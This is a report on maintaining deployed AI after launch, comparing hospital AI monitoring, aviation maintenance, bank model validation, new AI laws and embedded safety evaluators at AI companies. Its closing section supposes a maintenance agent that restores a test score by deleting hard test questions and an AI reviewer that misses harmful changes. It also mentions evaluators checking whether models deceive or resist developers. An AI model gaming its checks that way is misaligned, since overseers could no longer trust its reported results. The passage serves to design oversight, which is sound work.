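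Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose correcting the records mathematically instead. Let *P(A)* be the share of patients whom the model flags, *P(D | A)* the share of flagged patients who fall ill, and *CE* the change in the overall rate of illness caused by using the model. The share of warnings that would have been correct if nobody had acted is

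*P(D | A) − CE / P(A)*

In the middle column, the model's warnings reduced sepsis from 100 to 60 cases in 1,000, so *CE* is −0.04. The formula correctly gives 0.20 + 0.04 / 0.20, or 40%.

*CE* is hard to determine because the hospital never sees what would have happened without the warnings. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it since the hospital installed the model. If staff had prevented 40 cases but the hospital estimated 20, the formula would give 30%, and a model that had not deteriorated would seem to have lost a quarter of its accuracy. The estimate of how well the treatment works can also be wrong if doctors tend to give it to sicker patients for reasons missing from the records, and no test can rule that out.

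The evidence for this method comes from simulations, in which the corrected figures stayed close to the true values while the uncorrected ones were far off. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's sepsis model calculates a new score every 15 minutes.

Another approach compares patients just on either side of the alert threshold. If a model raises an alert at 30, a patient who scores 30 is much like one who scores 29, but only the first gets an alert. Comparing many such patients shows the alert's effect without hiding scores from anyone. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this to models and thresholds that change over time, by accounting for the scores a patient would have had under each version. However, the result applies to patients near the threshold and may not hold for the sickest ones.

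Hospitals could also check whether fewer patients get sepsis. Ansari and colleagues point out that the number may not improve if doctors distrust the model or have no good treatment, and that an improvement may be due to the season. Few developers address these problems. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for such models, does not require developers to describe how treatment might affect a model's later performance.

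### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

Image analysis mostly avoids this problem, because outlining a kidney on a scan does not change the kidney. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, maintains 17 algorithms that its radiology department has put into use since 2019. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline or measure organs, and people review the results.

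The team began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024, when it wrote a plan for each algorithm that included an analysis of risks and hazards. The checks run on three schedules:

| How often | What they cover | Who carries them out | What leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Crashes, memory use, wrong results that staff notice | IT staff | An automatic email, or a report from the person who saw the error |
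| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, scanner settings, types of patient | The AI team, with dashboards for managers | A count outside its usual limits, a new scanner model, or a setting outside the earlier range |
| Yearly | All of the above, plus users' opinions | The AI team | A radiology AI committee requires a review of each algorithm |

The simplest measurement, a weekly count of each algorithm's runs, revealed two of the faults. In one, an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain suddenly stopped running, after usually running about 29 times a week. The AI itself was fine, but technologists had changed the description attached to the scans, so the software no longer recognised them. The renamed field in the airline's booking software caused the same fault. Staff ran the algorithm on request until engineers corrected the routing rules.

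The other algorithm outlined the prostate for radiotherapy, and its count fell to zero after a change in the hospital's computer systems. When the team asked, the doctor responsible said another model could do the job, so the team retired the algorithm.

A count of zero is less informative for rare tasks. If scans arrive independently, an algorithm that averages 29 runs a week will practically never have a week with no runs by chance, but one that averages three, as one of Mayo's does, will have two or three such weeks a year.

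A slower fault caused an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck to crash more often during 2024. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to finish a case when the algorithm failed, compared with 19 when it worked. They reported the crashes one by one, but each case looked unique. The running average of the crash rate also stayed below 5%, which hid the rise in the monthly rate. The yearly review compared all the scans and found that most failures occurred on scans from a new type of CT scanner. The direct cause was that these scans often had larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. Some jobs ran for over an hour before they failed. The team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm and began work on a replacement.

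One alarm was caused by user error rather than a fault. Use of an algorithm that measures body composition rose sharply because a new user was approving its results while looking for those of another algorithm. The team improved its training materials in response.

These are good catches. Before 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing. But the programme is much better at finding missing results than wrong ones. The team learns of a badly placed outline mainly when somebody reports it, and it saves people's corrections for only three of the algorithms. Cook and colleagues run the programme themselves and do not estimate how many errors it misses.

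The programme also depends on people looking at the results. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals could then no longer compare the software's reading with a doctor's, so the paper proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

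### How many hospitals check?

Mayo is probably unusual. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, and heavily reliant on informal feedback. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* discusses methods borrowed from industry, including FMEA and control charts, but these are proposals and don't show that hospitals use the methods.

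The best available figure is that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. It comes from a national sample cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. The survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive models they monitored, and the analysis counted only hospitals that monitored most or all of them. If the 58.1% follows the same rule, some of the remaining hospitals may monitor a few models. Either way, the hospitals reported on themselves, and a yearly meeting could count as monitoring just as Mayo's daily alerts would.

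*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of AI in patient care. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This evidence is too weak to support Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends once the software goes live, because researchers often write up a project soon after launch and may leave out routine supervision. Yesil also does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal.

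Similarly, only two of the 20 studies reviewed in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* evaluated a tool after it had entered clinical use, and one of those relied on interviews with 16 clinicians. Both reviews are better evidence of what researchers publish than of what hospitals do.

### Updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including many AI programs, before they go on sale. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again, which discourages it from retraining a model. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks.

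The plan for software that finds lung nodules might say that the company will retrain the model on images from new scanners, and will release the new version only if it finds at least 92% of the nodules in a fixed test set without more false alarms than before. The company can release an update that passes without a new application, unless the update also looks for broken ribs, which the plan did not mention. OpenAI and Anthropic promised similar change control after their faults, but here a regulator sees the pass mark before anyone knows the result.

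The FDA has moved more slowly on monitoring. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, says that the agency's frameworks increasingly emphasise monitoring and controlled changes, but few products seem to have caught up. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release.

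Many devices also lack evidence of the benefit that maintenance should preserve. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device the agency had cleared by December 2025 and found studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three. A program that warns of sepsis needs such a study, though one that removes noise from scans may not.

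The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes regular retesting at intervals that grow longer as a device proves stable. That would suit equipment that fails mostly early in its life, as on Nowlan and Heap's curve F. But Mayo's artery algorithm had been in use for about three years when the new scanners arrived, so its record of stability would have lengthened the interval between tests just before the problems began. A hospital would also need to retest after changes like this.

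A change control plan would not have prevented any of Mayo's faults either, because none of them came from an update to the algorithm. If a manufacturer retrains a warning system on hospital records, its plan has to account for the patients whom earlier warnings saved from sepsis. Otherwise the test of the new model can have the same flaw as its training. In the hospital that prevented nine tenths of the flagged cases, a new model that ignored all 200 flagged patients would miss only eight recorded cases of sepsis. If the hospital then relied on that model, the warnings would stop and 80 of 200 such patients would develop sepsis.

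## Who should maintain a deployed model?

The fictional airline already has a clear division of labour for aircraft maintenance. The manufacturer supplies maintenance instructions and must report certain defects to the regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The airline runs the maintenance programme, and licensed mechanics sign for the work. The regulator can order repairs.

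The airline has most of the responsibility. FAA's *Maintenance, preventive maintenance, and alterations programs* (2022) requires it to have an inspection programme, competent staff and adequate facilities, and to release an aircraft to service only if it is airworthy. A neighbouring rule in the eCFR, the government's online code, makes the airline primarily responsible for the whole aircraft, including its engines and parts. The airline can pay another company to do the work, but it remains responsible, according to the full text at CustomsMobile.

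If the FAA finds a dangerous defect in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, and the operator must comply, as RotatePilot's *14 CFR 91.403* explains. The FAA can also order a smaller carrier to change an inadequate maintenance programme, though the carrier has 30 days to ask for reconsideration, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Subpart J Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*. For the most critical repairs, US rules don't let the mechanic who did the work also carry out the required inspection.

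AI has only parts of this system. The engineer who edits a system prompt needs no licence. When an airline rents a model, the developer can alter the servers behind it without telling the airline, whereas an aircraft manufacturer could not swap an engine unannounced.

### What each party can see and change

The developer holds the weights, the training records and the server logs. It can retrain the model, restore an older version or measure activations, but it doesn't know the airline's refund policy and rarely learns how a dispute ended. The airline knows both and controls the prompt, the documents and the filter, but it can't look inside the model. Customers can't change any of this, but they are often the first to notice a fault, as the users of Claude Code were. An outside inspector has no product to defend but sees only what the other parties agree to show.

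Some faults show up only when customers combine their results. Suppose a new model version lowers the accuracy of refund answers from 98% to 97% at 100 airlines. Under the earlier sample-size formula for comparing two versions, detecting that drop takes about 3,800 checked answers from before the change and as many from after it. An airline that checks 50 answers a month would need more than six years to collect the second batch. If all 100 airlines sent their results to the developer, the developer would have 5,000 checked answers in the first month. Aircraft manufacturers benefit in the same way from reports across a fleet, and a model developer could ask for such reports in its contracts.

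For the airline's assistant, the duties might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Keep refund policies current | The refund department | Notice from the lawyers when a rule changes |
| Check a sample of refund answers | Refund specialists who did not write the prompt | Complete conversation logs |
| Test the harm filter | The airline's engineers | Notice of any update that touches it |
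| Test the model and its servers | The developer | Failure reports from customers |
| Announce new versions, server changes and shutdown dates | The developer | A contact at the airline who reads the notices |
| Approve a change to the prompt or software | An engineer who did not make it | Test results from before and after |
| Collect complaints and pass on patterns | Customer service | A simple way for customers to dispute an answer |
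| Switch the assistant off | A duty manager, day or night | Enough staff to take the conversations |
| Examine the records and repeat some tests | An outside inspector, yearly and after a serious failure | Logs that the airline cannot edit |

The fifth row is the most likely to go wrong. The developer may not consider a new memory setting on its servers a change to the model, even though such settings can weaken refusals. The contract should therefore list the kinds of change that require notice.

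### Developer, deployer or outsider?

The first argument for leaving most of the work to the developer is cost. If 1,000 companies each spent $20,000 on the same tests of a new model version, they would spend $20 million on something the developer could do once. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, makes a similar argument for hospitals in DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026). McCaney expects nearly every product a hospital buys to contain an AI model that updates on the vendor's schedule. Many will arrive inside personnel or accounting software that no AI committee reviews. Since no hospital can monitor them all, McCaney thinks hospitals will have to choose vendors partly by how well the vendors monitor their models.

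Other hospital executives also want vendors to stay involved. In *'AI is a living organism'*, Dyrda (2026) discussed what vendors owe hospitals after installation with two chief medical information officers, Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians. Developers accept part of this duty. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic states that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. The airline needs a broader promise than that, because a safe model can still quote last year's refund rule.

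A developer that maintains its own model may measure the wrong thing, as Epic did when it defined sepsis by billing codes. It also has a commercial reason to prefer a flattering measure. Customers can reduce this problem by writing their own standard into the contract. The airline, for example, could require 98 correct answers out of 100 on questions it has graded. But it would have to regrade those questions whenever its policy changed, so it would still do part of the maintenance.

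Lawyers tend to hold the deployer primarily responsible. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), Alaap Shah of the law firm Epstein Becker Green argues that hospitals cannot outsource responsibility for AI to their vendors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal likewise held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. RCM also provides a reason to choose the deployer, which knows best what the system has to do.

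Few deployers may be able to afford to maintain a model. Diaz (2026) reports in *Mayo AI chief* that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer has found maintenance costs far higher than expected, and Mayo is one of the best-equipped hospital groups in the country. DHInsights reports that at another health system, programs that move urgent scans to the front of the queue required training for doctors and new compliance work that the business case had left out. According to McCaney, UCLA Health's IT staff grew from under 300 before it installed Epic's records system in 2013 to more than 1,000. Those staff support all of the hospital's software, so the growth is weak evidence about the cost of AI.

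Aviation partly answers this, because an operator responsible for maintenance doesn't have to do it all in-house. A small hospital could likewise hire a specialist or share one with its neighbours. It could also install fewer systems and let the harmless ones run to failure. If it can't pay anyone to check a sepsis model, it left upkeep out of the price when it decided to buy. The American Medical Association takes a middle position. Its new brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). This is sensible as long as every task has one owner, because shared tasks can easily go undone.

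Supporters of independent maintenance mostly want outsiders to inspect models and would leave the repairs to the developer. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't check, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

The blogger SE Gyges doubts that such inspectors have enough power. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR itself had disclosed those ties and that it shares a building with some AI companies' staff.

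METR has since answered some of this criticism. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published the second finding. But the review doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, because METR can publish a disagreement but has no power comparable to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft.

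Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that the science of losing control of AI has no settled standards yet for auditors to check claims against. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself. This objection is much weaker for the airline's assistant, because anyone with the policy and a sample of answers can check whether 98 in 100 are right.

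The best arrangement for the airline is close to the one it has for its aircraft. It should own the maintenance programme, because only the airline can say what counts as a failure. The developer should maintain the model and servers and report changes. Outsiders are worth paying for where a failure would be serious or the people who run the system have a reason to overlook one.

### How banks separate builders from checkers

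At a bank, one team builds a model, for instance to predict which borrowers will default, and people who did not build it test its data, assumptions and results. These validators may work for the bank rather than an outside firm, but they need enough authority to object.

In April 2026, US regulators replaced a 2011 letter on model risk management with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance calls for effective independent challenge of models and for oversight of vendors. It also covers monitoring after a model enters use.

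Regulators can't enforce the guidance directly. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the issuing agencies as promising not to criticize banks for non-compliance. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says criticism can still follow if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. So a bank that skips validation faces criticism only if the omission contributes to one of those outcomes.

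The guidance also leaves out the systems that most resemble the airline's assistant. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it excludes generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. It therefore covers a bank's credit model but not its chatbot. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

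The airline can apply the principle at little cost. The refund specialist who checks the answers should not report to the manager who promised that the assistant would save money.

### Which failures do the laws cover?

New laws on AI give some of these duties legal force, but they cover very different kinds of failure.

| Law | Who must act | Duty | From | Gradual decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
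| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system as the provider instructs and report risks | The same dates | Yes, if the instructions say what to measure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | No |
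| New York's RAISE Act | Such developers with revenue above $500 million | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Undergo an annual independent audit | 2028 | Probably only if it weakens protection against severe harm |

The European dates come from an amendment that took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the deadlines for New York and California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits.

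The European law comes closest to industrial maintenance. The provider's role is like an aircraft manufacturer's, the deployer's is like an airline's, and information is supposed to pass between them. If a hiring program slowly became worse at judging applicants, the provider's monitoring should reveal the decline even without a serious incident. The deployer's duty depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions are only to "monitor performance", a deployer could comply by looking at a chart of response times. A company that builds a high-risk system around a rented model can be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

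The American incident rules cover disasters and near-disasters. California's definition includes, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Nothing in OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their seven faults suggests that any would have qualified, although the faults affected many people. Limiting the rules to severe incidents is reasonable for an emergency service, which could do little with reports of slightly worse code. But it means that these laws would not have revealed the decline in Claude Code any sooner.

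The airline's refund assistant probably falls outside all of these duties. The EU's high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit and education, and the state laws apply to the model's developer. The airline would still face ordinary liability, as Air Canada did, but that compensates only customers who complain, not everyone who believed the wrong answer. Medical AI is better covered because the FDA can approve planned updates in advance.

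### Inspectors with desks at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who report their conclusions. Anthropic has compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

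EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the terms at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes the agreements at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
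|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What it may publish | Its findings, without a veto | Two reports; what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
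| What the company may redact | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's terms disappointed many researchers, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Even so, Apollo may talk only to staff OpenAI has approved, unless OpenAI agrees to more. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Transluce says its access is not comparable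 to an employee's.

Their right to describe these limits is valuable. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can learn that evidence is missing, though not what it was. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and a British parliamentary committee recently asked to see what the company had removed from METR's report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf because the material is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Bank examiners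 have less of this problem because their authority comes from the state, and the bank cannot edit what they report to the state.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies such a delay, and it makes sense when publication would help an attacker. But when a fault is already giving customers wrong answers, a delay leaves them uninformed, so evaluators need a fixed limit on how long they wait to publish.

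None of this would help the airline much, because the evaluators are studying whether powerful models deceive or resist their developers, mostly during training and internal use. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also warns in EconoTimes that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. Most of the faults Anthropic explained in 2025 and 2026 were in such software.

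### Models that nobody can recall

Everything so far assumes that the developer still controls the model. With an *openly released* model, such as the Qwen3-32B that Verint chose, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers. The developer can't see how the model performs in service, restore an earlier version for its users or withdraw it.

The developer of an open model can publish a warning and a corrected version, but nobody keeps a register of who has copies of the model. Aviation directives can reach every aircraft owner because the owners are registered. Suppose 1,000 companies run a defective open model, 80% of them see the warning, and 70% of those install the correction within a month. After that month, 440 companies would still be running the defective version.

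The repair is harder when the deployed model is a changed copy. If one firm compresses the model, another fine-tunes the compressed copy and the airline uses the result, correcting the original doesn't fix the airline's copy. Someone has to repeat the compression and fine-tuning on the new weights, then test the refusals again. The airline should therefore record where its copy came from, what each firm did to it and its *checksum*, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if the weights do.

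Open release also removes some of the airline's difficulties. The weights stay the same until the airline replaces them, and no shutdown date forces it to switch. Its engineers can measure activations directly. Outside inspectors can repeat one another's tests without asking the developer, and Solaiman thinks repeating them may require access to the weights anyway. But the airline or its hosting company takes over the duties that the table assigns to the developer, so a company with two engineers may be better off renting a model.

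No division of maintenance work helps when the operator doesn't want the safeguards. An operator who has deliberately removed a model's refusals won't install a version that restores them.

### AI agents as mechanics

Companies can also give maintenance work to AI agents. An agent could compare all the airline's policy documents every night, find the outdated ones and draft corrections, a task that few people would do well for long. Anthropic found the Claude Code deletion bug with an automated reviewer, which is encouraging, although it is only one case.

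An AI that reviews an agent's changes may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent proposes 200 changes a month, of which six are harmful. If the reviewer misses 10% of the harmful changes, about seven get through in a year. If it misses half, as one of Yang's AI judges missed half of the other's mistakes, 36 get through. A person who spent ten minutes on each proposal would need 33 hours a month, so the airline would probably have to limit human approval to the changes that could do the most damage, such as those to refund rules and filter thresholds.

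An agent may also raise a test score without repairing anything. If its task is to restore the assistant's score to 98% and it can edit the test questions, it could delete the hard ones. The agent should therefore have no access to the tests, the logs or the controls that switch it off. It also needs its own anchor set of past faults that people have diagnosed.

Aviation has a usable rule for supervision. In the edition printed by the US government's publisher (GPO, 2010), the person directly in charge of maintenance need not watch every worker constantly but must be available when a decision requires higher authority. For the airline, this means an agent can remove an outdated document from the search overnight without approval, provided the removal is easy to undo, but must reach a person at any hour before loosening the harm filter.
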